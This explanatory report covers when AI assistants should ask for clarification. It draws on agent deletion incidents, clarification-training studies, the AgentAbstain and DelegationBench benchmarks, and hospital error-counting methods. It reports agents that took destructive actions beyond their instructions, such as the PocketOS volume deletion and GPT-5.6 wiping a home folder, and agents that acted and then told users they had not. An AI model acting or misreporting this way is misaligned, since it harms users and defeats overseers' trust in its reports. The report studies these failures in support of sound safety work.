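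The name could refer to two companies, but the people who wrote the task knew of only one. The model was better placed to notice the other. BTW Media reports that it recognised evidence that the company was real but continued, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. A question at that point would have stopped the mistake, since the testers knew they hadn't meant a real business. Freestone (2026) argues in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* that only a name separated the fictional target from the real one, when a technical limit on which systems the model could reach should have done so. Freestone works for a company that sells access controls, but the point is sound, because such a limit works even when neither the user nor the agent suspects that the name is ambiguous.

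### Incidents in which nobody named the target

The best-known deletion of 2026 happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, and wasn't caused by an ambiguous request. On 24 April, its founder, Jer Crane, had the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with a password or key and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live customer data and the recent backups, which were both on that volume.

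Crane hadn't asked for any deletion, so there was no reference to misunderstand. The agent chose the target itself and later wrote that it had guessed the volume belonged only to the staging environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that a chatbot's account of its own reasons can be unreliable. It is better established that rental firms had customers at the counter the next morning and no record of their bookings.

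A gate that compared names might not have helped, because the agent supplied an exact identifier that matched one volume but was wrong about what that volume contained. A check could have caught this by requiring evidence that no live system used the volume, or by showing Crane a message such as "this volume holds live customer data". Railway's system asked for no confirmation. The data was eventually recovered, and according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect. The delay makes deletions reversible for every user and agent, whatever caused the mistake.

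OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete. The Decoder reports that in a handful of cases the model tried to change the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, and accidentally wiped the whole folder. The model had unrestricted access, and OpenAI called the deletions an honest mistake. Again, the wrong target came from a command the model had written, not from the user's wording.

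Software can check for some of these errors without understanding the request. For example, a delete command can use a variable to stand for a folder's location. If the variable has no value, the command may delete much more than intended. A July 2026 update makes Claude Code's auto mode ask before it runs a sweeping delete command with an unresolved variable, according to Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes*.

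## Training assistants when to ask

Developers usually finish training a language model with preference training. People or other models compare several replies to the same message, and the training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Whether the model later guesses what a user means or asks depends on which kind of reply the raters preferred.

### Why ratings of single replies favour guessing

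*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that preference training may discourage questions. Raters normally see the conversation so far and rank possible next replies. A complete answer looks useful immediately, but a question's benefit comes from the answer that follows it, which raters never see.

Suppose five people ask who won the football championship. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. An answer about American football satisfies three of them, while asking "Which kind of football?" satisfies none of them yet. If all five reply and then get the right answer, asking was the better choice, but a rater who sees only the assistant's first response can't observe that.

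*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wanted code to split a text file into words. One reply immediately gave code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another began by asking about the user's preferences. A judge model rated the first reply as more helpful, although its code was wrong. When the reward included the next few turns, the question scored much higher. This is only one case, but it shows the problem that Zhang and colleagues describe.

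Single-reply ratings are also poor at separating useful questions from useless ones. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to ask questions, then tried to improve the models using a reward model built from 3.8 million single-reply comparisons. On a 100-point measure of how well the final answers matched what users wanted, one model gained 2.4 points and the others moved by less than one. When they instead ranked the questions by the answers they led to, all three models gained between five and seven points.

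### Rewarding a question for what follows

To rank the questions this way, the researchers simulated the rest of the conversation:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users, who each want a different answer, reply to each question.
3. The model answers each user.
4. Each question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer gets a score in the same way.

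Training then favours the reply with the higher score, or the direct answer if the scores are tied. This discourages useless questions, but it gives almost no weight to the user's time, because training favours a question even if it helps only one more simulated user than the direct answer does.

The method taught models to ask better questions, but was less successful at teaching them when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked for clarification on about 56% of trivia questions. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random while asking equally often. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly without help.

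Another result suggests that the simulated users were too helpful. A Llama 2 model that always asked scored 38.3 on unambiguous questions, while one that answered directly scored 25.4. The simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers threw out replies that stated it, but a reply could still contain a hint that a real user asking a trivia question couldn't give.

Wu and colleagues applied the idea to longer tasks. Their reward for a reply is the average result of several simulated continuations:

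reward = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity score)

They trained a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on programming conversations, then tested it on questions about short passages.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before this training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 after this training | 52.8% | 27.7% |
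| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

After training, the model asked about three times as often in both cases. If one request in ten were ambiguous, only about one in six of its questions would concern an ambiguous request, about the same share as before training. Part of the reward came from a judge model that rated how interactive the conversation was, which may have encouraged questions for their own sake.

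In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. They also finished faster than people whose assistant had only been instructed to ask questions, one of whom complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". But a question about tone can help a writer even when nothing is ambiguous, so these ratings don't show whether the model would ask which Alex to email.

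### Pairs that contrast asking with answering

Training can also show a model both asking and answering at the same point in a conversation. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, or ACT. It starts with conversations in which people have marked whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn. The recorded reply is the good example, and another model writes a bad example that takes the other action.

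During training, the model also writes its own reply. If it answers when it should have asked, or asks when it should have answered, its reply becomes the new bad example. If it chooses the right action, the researchers simulate the rest of the conversation and count the reply as good only if the final answer is acceptable, so the model gets no credit for asking a question that doesn't help.

In one test, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. A model trained only to copy the recorded replies gave the 2019 figure. The ACT model asked which year the user meant, was told 2018, and gave the right figure.

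ACT helped most when there were few examples. With 50 training conversations about financial tables, it scored 82.2 out of 100 for choosing correctly between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for copying. With 250 conversations, the scores were 89.6 and 86.9. On questions about reading passages, the results were mixed, and copying did slightly better on the same measure with 100 conversations. Without simulating the outcome, ACT's score for answers that followed a question fell from 57.2 to 50.1 in the 50-conversation test.

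Chen and colleagues say their biggest limitation is assuming that the labels are right. Even a correct ambiguity label doesn't show whether a question is worth asking. If two drafts differ by a comma, "send the draft" is ambiguous, and a model trained on that label would learn to ask which one.

### A shopping game with a price on questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy also trained a model to play their shopping game, which gives 1 point for a right answer and takes away 1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for each question. The assistant starts with a list of the items the customer could mean. It can ask about details such as brand, price, size or position, up to three times, and must then name an item. The average reward is:

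average reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

Before any training, the model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, asked questions in 51.9% of the clear cases and asked none in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.486 on average, lower than the 0.584 it scored when told to always answer immediately.

The first of those percentages overstates how often the model asked for needless clarification, because most of the "questions" were sales talk. The researchers' instructions didn't tell the model that it had to identify an item, and they counted any reply ending in a question mark as a question. In a separate set of cases, 234 of 368 opening questions were offers or follow-ups such as "Is there anything else you need help with?", and only six asked which item the customer meant. The model probably also failed to clarify ambiguous requests more than 73.9% of the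 time, since an offer to add something to the cart could count as asking.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then compared four kinds of training:

- Imitation copies an ideal player that knows the right item and always picks the question that best narrows the list.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) plays each case four times and reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. Every question in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it helped or not.
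- ArCHer trains a separate critic to estimate the value of asking and of answering, while also training the model that writes the replies.
- BACE, the researchers' own method, leaves the imitation-trained model unchanged. That model writes one possible question and one possible answer at each turn, and a small chooser, trained on the game's reward, picks between them. The chooser also receives a running list of the items still possible.

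The last three methods all start from the imitation-trained model. The table's last two columns show how often a method reached the right item after exactly as many questions as the ideal player needed.

| Method | Average reward | Right item | On time and right, two questions needed | On time and right, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.486 | 78.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 99.0% | 85.9% | 47.9% |
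| GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Nearly all the improvement came from imitation. GRPO and ArCHer made the model slightly worse, mostly because it stopped asking questions too soon. In one of GRPO's five training runs, it almost entirely stopped asking second questions. BACE avoided that decline but barely beat imitation. In the hardest group, it led by 27 cases to 23, out of 48. BACE helped a weaker starting model more, raising its reward from 0.908 to 0.945. That model had been trained without the extra cases the researchers generated.

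Reinforcement learning may have an advantage that this comparison doesn't show. Imitation needs an ideal player to copy, and it copies the same decisions whatever the penalty for asking a question. A method that learns from rewards could change its behaviour if the penalty for a question or a mistake changed.

But the game makes it very easy to decide whether to ask. In a clear case, the list contains only one item, so the model can decide by checking the list's length. Imitation training taught the model this almost perfectly with 150 examples. After training, more than 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained. A real assistant has to find the candidates first, and real customers don't always answer as precisely as the scripted one.

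### Credit for an informative question

A model can ask at the right moment but still ask a question that doesn't clear up the ambiguity. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes a user who wants a figure from a table that covers two years. One model asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. The model trained with the paper's method, CIGAsk, asks "Which period are you asking about?" and gets the figure right.

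CIGAsk rewards the second question by measuring how much the user's reply helps. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

information gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. If the reply only repeats the request, the probability doesn't change and the reward is zero.

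This score can't teach a model to start asking, because it applies only after the model has asked a question. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus based on a human label of whether the request was ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear request | −0.30 | 0 |

The researchers tested each part on questions about financial tables, using a seven-billion-parameter model.

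| Training reward | Answer score (out of 1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the label bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus did most to make the model ask, and the information gain improved its answers. But only 16% of these questions were ambiguous, so at the rates in the last row, about six in ten of the model's clarifying questions would be needless. The same method did much better when the starting model was Gemma 2, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones. Li and colleagues report a single training run for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

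Their results also show how much this training depends on the simulated user. When they used a small model in that role, only one of the eight replies they checked by hand was consistent with what the user meant. Bad answers train a model not to ask, and the assistant trained with this simulated user asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward for agents in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They train a separate small model, the clarifier, to work alongside an agent that handles simulated shop and airline requests. The clarifier gets a positive reward when an exchange with the user raises the estimated probability of the user's true goal. It gets zero for staying silent and can get a negative reward for a distracting question. The simulated user reveals details only when a question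 is specific and relevant, so that the clarifier can't get them by asking vague questions.

Across five agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and the tasks took only 0.3 more steps. A larger clarifier without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered the success rate. When Deng and colleagues replaced the information-gain reward with a judge that rated the quality of each question, success with one of the agents fell below the rate with no clarifier.

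The two studies disagree about whether the model being trained should also do the scoring. Deng and colleagues used that model to estimate the probabilities, and report that its reward rose steadily. When Li and colleagues tried the same thing, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. The tasks differ, so a fixed scorer may matter more in some settings than in others.

For an agent that acts, the bigger limitation of Deng and colleagues' system is that the clarifier can ask only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That is soon enough if a search returned the wrong order, but too late if the agent has already emailed the wrong Alex.

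### Do these rewards reflect harm?

The points in the shopping game make asking worthwhile below 95% confidence, provided that one question settles the matter. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right. If a wrong answer lost 10 points instead of 1, the reward for guessing would be:

expected reward for guessing = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Asking would still earn 0.9 points, so it would be better whenever *p* was below 10.9/11, or about 99.1%. With a loss of 100 points, the threshold is 99.9%. This is the same expected-harm rule, with the points lost for a wrong guess representing the harm.

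Changing the points in this game wouldn't teach a model anything about harm, however. BACE treats the remaining items as equally likely, so its best guess has a probability of either 100% or at most 50%. With two items left, a guess earns at most 0.5 on average, even if mistakes lose no points, and asking earns 0.9, so the best policy is to ask whatever the penalty. To learn to ask more often when mistakes are more harmful, a model would need cases where its confidence is between 50% and 100%. At 97% confidence, for example, guessing earns 0.94 on average if a mistake loses 1 point, so the assistant should guess. If a mistake loses 10 points, guessing earns 0.67, so it should ask.

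CIGAsk's bonus also implies a fixed threshold for asking. Asking is worth 0.60 more than not asking when a request is ambiguous and 0.30 less when it is clear, so the bonus alone favors asking when the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. These unequal values are the "asymmetric" part of the method, and they don't depend on the consequences of a mistake. The threshold is therefore the same for a lunch invitation and a list of job losses. Information gain doesn't account for those consequences either.

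### Training with a stated cost

The closest work instead varies the penalty for asking. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on the same requests with different penalties stated in its instructions. The model could guess, ask one question or answer for several meanings. Its reward was its accuracy, scored from 0 to 100, minus 0, 2 or 20 points for asking a question and a further penalty for each word of the answer.

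The table shows how often three models asked for clarification on trivia questions at each penalty for asking. The two Gemini models received instructions but not the special training.

| Price of a question | Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% |

The trained model asked less as the penalty for asking rose, and it also adjusted sensibly to penalties not used in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose, and Gemini 3 Flash adjusted only a little. Both Gemini models are well behind current models, which may handle such instructions better.

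Berant and colleagues' model learned to ask less overall when the penalty for asking rose, but it often stopped asking in the wrong cases. Among the trivia questions for which the best choice changed when the penalty went from 0 to 20, the model made the correct change in only 45%.

This training could still be adapted to account for harm, because the expected-harm rule depends only on how bad a question is relative to a mistake. If a mistake would be ten times as bad, a developer could tell the model that the penalty for questions and words is a tenth as large. But the developer has to supply that number, because the training doesn't teach the model to work out from "send Alex the list of job losses" that a mistake would be serious. A single penalty also can't describe a case in which one mistake is much worse than the other, such as putting salaries in an open folder when the user meant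 the managers' folder.

### Making serious mistakes cost more

A more direct method is to penalize each wrong choice in training in proportion to the harm it would do. Emailing the lunch invitation to the wrong Alex might lose 10 points, while emailing him the list of job losses might lose 1,000. None of these seven studies tried this. They trained models with at most nine billion parameters, using rewards from later turns, contrasting pairs, ambiguity labels, information gain and varying penalties for asking questions.

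Rough penalties would be enough, so raters could sort requests into a few levels of harm, much as Suresh Babu and Indukuri sort an agent's tools from low risk to critical. But the probability of each meaning matters as much as the penalty. Berant and colleagues treat all the meanings of a request as equally likely, so a model trained that way with large penalties would learn to give far too much weight to rare ones.

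The most likely side effect of this training is that the model asks too often, even if its probabilities are good. If it loses 1 point for a question and 1,000 for a mistake, it should guess only when it is more than 99.9% confident. A model that can't estimate its confidence that precisely could score well in training by asking about every medicine and every confidential file. Simulated users would make this worse, because they read the hundredth question as carefully as the first. Training could include simulated users who start approving things without reading them after too many questions, so that the penalty for needless questions is realistic.

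Some training methods would cancel the larger penalty. GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each score and divides by the spread. If the model makes three right guesses and one wrong one, scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1 become 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. If the mistake loses 1,000 points instead of 1, the adjusted scores are the same. Rare mistakes may also not appear at all. If each guess is 98% likely to be right, all four will be right 92% of the time, and the model will learn that guessing was fine. A developer would need to keep the size of the penalty and average the results over all the candidates, as Berant and colleagues do, instead of relying on a few guesses.

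Training on matched requests that differ only in the harm a mistake would do could reduce over-asking, because it stops the model from deciding when to ask based on ambiguity alone. ACT's contrasting pairs would suit this well, since the better action in one case is the worse one in the other. The training set should also include serious requests with only one possible referent, or the model may learn to ask whenever a request sounds serious.

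| | Lunch invitation | List of job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Only one Alex in the contacts | send | send |
| Two Alexes, 98% sure which one | send | ask which Alex |

None of the seven studies trained a model on cases like these. Berant and colleagues came closest by repeating the same request with different penalties for asking a question, but they stated the penalty in the model's instructions. In a matched case, the model would have to recognise the difference from the request itself. The examples would need to vary widely, because a model could pass this small set by learning to ask whenever it sees "job losses". Other pairs could keep the alarming words and change the consequences. For example, an assistant should take care over which drug the user means when asked "How much hydralazine should I take?", but it can simply answer "eleven" when asked how many letters "hydralazine" has.

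## Testing whether an assistant asks when it matters

A useful test counts mistakes and questions together, and takes into account how much harm each mistake would do. If the test measured only accuracy, an assistant that guessed which Alex the user meant and was right 98% of the time would do well, even if one of its mistakes sent a list of job losses to the wrong person. Rewarding only questions would also be misleading, because an assistant could do well by always asking "Which Alex?", even when the user knows only one.

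Developers can also improve one of these figures without making the assistant better at choosing when to ask. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents instructions that either encouraged or discouraged questions. Agents encouraged to ask did so a lot on ambiguous tasks, but also on fully specified ones. Those discouraged from asking asked fewer needless questions, but often silently picked a default when the task was ambiguous.

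Declining to answer has the same problem. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the number of wrong answers without improving any decision. If an assistant that would get 10 of 100 questions wrong declines a random half, it gives only about five wrong answers, but about 10% of its answers are still wrong. The paper therefore separates coverage, the share of questions answered, from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

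### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what matters for ambiguous references:

- The wrong-referent rate is the share of requests in which the assistant answers about the wrong thing or acts on it. It includes requests where the assistant asked first, since the user may have misread the question.
- Harm-weighted error is the total harm from those mistakes divided by the number of requests.
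- The over-asking rate is the share of requests that needed no question but got one anyway.
- The separation rate is the share of questions whose answer depends on which candidate the user means.

Suppose two assistants each send 1,000 messages to people called Alex. A misdirected lunch invitation counts as 10 units of harm, and a misdirected list of job losses counts as 1,000. Each assistant asks 100 questions, one about the lists and the other about the invitations, and makes no mistakes after asking. When they guess, both are right 98% of the time.

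| | Asks about job losses | Asks about lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected invitations (out of 900) | 18 | 16 |
| Misdirected lists (out of 100) | 0 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Total harm from mistakes | 180 | 2,160 |
| Harm-weighted error | 0.18 | 2.16 |

The assistants have the same accuracy and the same question rate, but one does 12 times as much harm. A test that deducts the same number of points for every mistake can't detect this difference, and BACE's 99.2% accuracy comes from a game of that kind. But harm-weighted error depends heavily on luck, because two mistakes account for 2,000 of the 2,160, so a tester should also report the number of mistakes at each level of harm.

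The over-asking rate depends on which requests count as needing no question. This is why the action gate could score 0% even though it deferred needlessly.

To measure how well a question separates the candidates, a tester can put it to several simulated users, one for each candidate, and check whether their answers differ. Dutta and colleagues instead count poor questions across a conversation, and give an irrelevant question less weight if the model asks it early. When a request has two meanings and one point to settle, an irrelevant question at the start counts half as much as one asked after the user has settled it. This seems fair, because a model has more reason to explore before it knows what the user wants.

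### Matched cases

In a matched test, the cases differ in one respect at a time. The tester can raise the stakes without changing the user's words, keep the stakes the same but add context that makes clear which one the user means, or replace a name that closely resembles one other name with a name that closely resembles two.

For drug names, the test could use two misspellings of cyclosporine. "Cyclosporne" is one letter away from cyclosporine and three from cycloserine, the tuberculosis drug. "Cyclosorine" is one letter away from both. With each misspelling, the user asks for the usual dose after saying either that they are labelling a prop bottle for a school play or that they are about to take a tablet.

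| What the user types | Prop for a play | About to take a tablet |
|---|---|---|
| "cyclosporne" | answer about cyclosporine | name cyclosporine and its use, then answer |
| "cyclosorine" | answer about cyclosporine and state the assumption | ask what the label says |
| "cyclosorine", and mentions a kidney transplant | answer about cyclosporine | name cyclosporine and its use, then answer |

The assistant should also say, in every row of the last column, that anyone about to take a tablet should follow the dose on their own prescription.

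For contact names, the user always says "Send Alex the file", and only the file and the context change.

| Contacts and context | Lunch menu | List of job losses |
|---|---|---|
| One Alex | send | send |
| Two Alexes, with recent emails making Kim 98% likely | send to Kim and say so | ask which Alex |
| Two Alexes, and the user has just said that the file is for Alex Kim | send to Kim | send to Kim |

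Only one of the six cells in each table calls for a question, so an assistant that never asks still gets five out of six right, or 83%. That score is misleadingly high, because the assistant ignores the stakes.

Scoring the cases in pairs solves this. In the contact table, the case that calls for a question is paired with each of three that don't: the lunch menu in the same row, the list when there is only one Alex, and the list when the user has named Kim. The assistant gets a point for a pair only if it handles both cases correctly, so an assistant that always asks or never asks scores zero. An assistant that asks at random with probability *q* gets a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

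A full test would need many such sets, with names and files the developer hasn't used in training. Several people should also label the right behaviour independently, because they may disagree about whether 98% is a fair reading of the emails.

### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN*, a benchmark by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026), uses this kind of paired scoring. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. One version of each task gives the agent everything it needs, and the other changes a single detail so that the agent should ask or refuse.

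The pairs cover eight reasons to hold back. One is a missing detail, as when a user asks the assistant to send "the patient's record" without saying which patient. Another is an instruction with several meanings, such as "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. Others include failed tools, conflicting evidence and high-stakes actions that the user shows no sign of having thought through.

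Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows three of them and the average.

| | Acted correctly | Held back correctly | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

On average, models got both right about 51% of the time when details were missing and 39% when instructions had several meanings. The top two models are effectively tied overall, but Opus correctly held back more often, which matters more when mistakes are serious. Its lower score for acting doesn't necessarily mean it asked needless questions, since it could also have failed to complete the required action.

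The models were no better at holding back on tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than on tasks that only called for a report (58.5% and 61.8%). This suggests the risk of doing damage didn't make them more careful, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison isn't matched.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should not have acted, it acted and then told the user it hadn't. A tester who read only the final message would count these runs as successes, so Liu and colleagues also checked which tools the agent had used. In another 17.8% of the runs, the agent took no action but neither asked nor refused, leaving the user without a clear explanation.

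Each model tried each task once, and its overall score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Newer models may do better. A task ends if the agent asks a question, so the results don't show whether the question would have identified the right referent.

### Tests that vary the stakes

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) varies the stakes more directly. Ten models read short scenarios and chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Of the benchmark's 48 matched pairs, 12 are meant to change only how serious a mistake would be, and another 12 only whether the user can undo the action.

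Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model did, in 73.4% of the scenarios. But raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs. The other nine models acted less often when the stakes were higher, by 15 to 65 percentage points.

To show how misleading agreement with the annotators can be, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risk words and phrases about missing information. The rule agreed with them more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

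Matched pairs are also hard to write. A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility changed something else too, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 41.7 to 12 points, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 65 to 100.

All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out the task than when they judged a proposed action. For Flash-Lite, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause isn't clear because the two settings differed in several ways. Even so, anyone testing an agent should have it do the task instead of asking what it would do.

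DelegationBench's stakes pairs are about permission ("May I permanently delete this file?"). It tests missing facts separately ("Which of the two reports do you mean?"). AgentAbstain includes ambiguous instructions but doesn't vary the harm while keeping the ambiguity the same. So neither benchmark covers the contact table's comparison between a lunch menu and a list of job losses.

Other studies suggest ways to write the missing cases. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicting information, keeps the document the same and changes one sentence about the task. In the high-stakes version, a particular audience will rely on the result, which carries professional or institutional authority. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes shopping requests ambiguous by removing details such as "black" or "leather". A tester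 who does this should check that more than one product fits the shortened request.

Researchers can also vary the penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests whether changing the penalty for an error affects whether models answer or abstain. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) varies the points deducted for asking an expert. When the deduction was so large that every request lost points, three small models reduced their request rates by at most 2.1 percentage points. A score-maximising model would have reduced them by 14.5 to 41.8 percentage points.

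In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) conclude from two experiments that people tend to ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss. Giving people the same matched cases as the assistant would show whether the test's standard for correct behaviour is reasonable.

### Simulated users are too helpful

Many tests use a language model to play the user, because hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

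Simulated users tended to give too much information at once. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one asks for help with "a return under Sarah". The agent has to work out which Sarah and which order the real customer means, but has nothing to ask the simulated one. *UserProxyBench* (2026) also describes a simulated user who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it.

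Changing the model that simulates the user can also change an agent's measured success rate, by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The agent did worse with simulated users than with real ones on hard tasks, but better on moderately difficult ones.

Dutta and colleagues restrict the simulated user to stating preferences from a fixed list. With GPT-5 playing the user, this reduced the rate at which the user gave away too much from 3.1% to 1.7%. But their simulated user still corrects every wrong assumption. A test of near-miss guesses should include users who overlook some of these errors, at a rate based on studies of people.

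Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check that the main conclusions hold.

### How many tests would show that an error is rare?

A test with no mistakes doesn't show that mistakes never happen. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is:

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

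To find the highest error rate that remains reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%. For small error rates, the solution is close to:

upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper limit, sometimes called the rule of three.

| Trials with no errors | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
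| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error. Even that rate may be too high for a widely used system. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) notes that an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would still produce about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States.

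The trials must also be independent. Running 30 cases 100 times each gives 3,000 results but covers only 30 situations. The action gate took no wrong-entity actions in 300 runs, which would put the upper limit on the rate of such actions at 1% if the runs were independent. But the runs covered only 60 tasks, and 60 independent runs with no such actions would put the limit at 5%.

A tester can save effort by concentrating on risky requests. Suppose only 1 request in 100 involves a name that could be dangerously confused with another, and the assistant makes no wrong choices on the rest. An error rate of 10% on the risky requests would then mean 1 error in 1,000 requests overall, so 30 risky trials without a mistake would be enough to support that upper limit. The saving depends on both assumptions. If the tester has overlooked some of the drugs that people confuse, the real rate could be much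 higher.

### How hospitals count corrected mistakes

Hospitals can detect some mistakes without running a test, by looking for orders that a clinician cancels and quickly replaces. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called retract-and-reorder. The standard version for wrong-patient errors counts orders that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10. If the clinician changes only the dose, the original dose was probably wrong.

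In 2018, clinicians in one large health system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them (1.8%) within 30 minutes. They reordered 112,114 of these with a changed detail, such as the dose, and 11,537 for a different patient. The remaining 262,314 included orders for the wrong drug, mistaken orders that nobody replaced, and cancellations that weren't errors, so the 1.8% is not an error rate.

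The software searches for new events every 30 minutes, and a researcher phones the clinician within six hours to help determine whether each event was a real error. The researcher asks open questions about what happened instead of asking the clinician to admit a mistake. Two other clinicians then classify the event separately and count it as a false alarm if they are unsure.

In one example, 130 of 151 events that suggested the wrong dosing frequency were real errors (86%). Garrod and colleagues report 76.2% for wrong-patient events. The signal was less reliable in the Illinois alert study, where clinicians confirmed only about a quarter of the suspected drug mix-ups. False alarms can occur when a new test result arrives or when two forms of an order are equally suitable.

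The calls can also reveal what causes errors. In interviews, 80.6% of wrong-patient orders were attributed to interruptions and only 10.6% to clicking the next name on a list, which researchers had suspected was a common cause. Moving the names further apart would therefore have prevented few of the errors.

### Reading the same signal from an assistant's users

An assistant's developer could look for a similar sequence. For example, the assistant schedules an email to Alex Kumar, the user cancels it, and the same email goes to Alex Kim a few minutes later. In a chat, the user might reply "no, the other Alex", or ask the same question again with "hydroxyzine" instead of "hydralazine". The changed name shows which two candidates the assistant confused.

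The developer would need to check a sample of these events with users soon afterwards, because some people change their minds or correct their own typing. "What made you change this?" is a better question than "Did the assistant make a mistake?", which suggests an answer. Spector and colleagues wait three months before contacting the same clinician again, and a developer should set a similar limit so that the research doesn't add to the unnecessary questions users receive.

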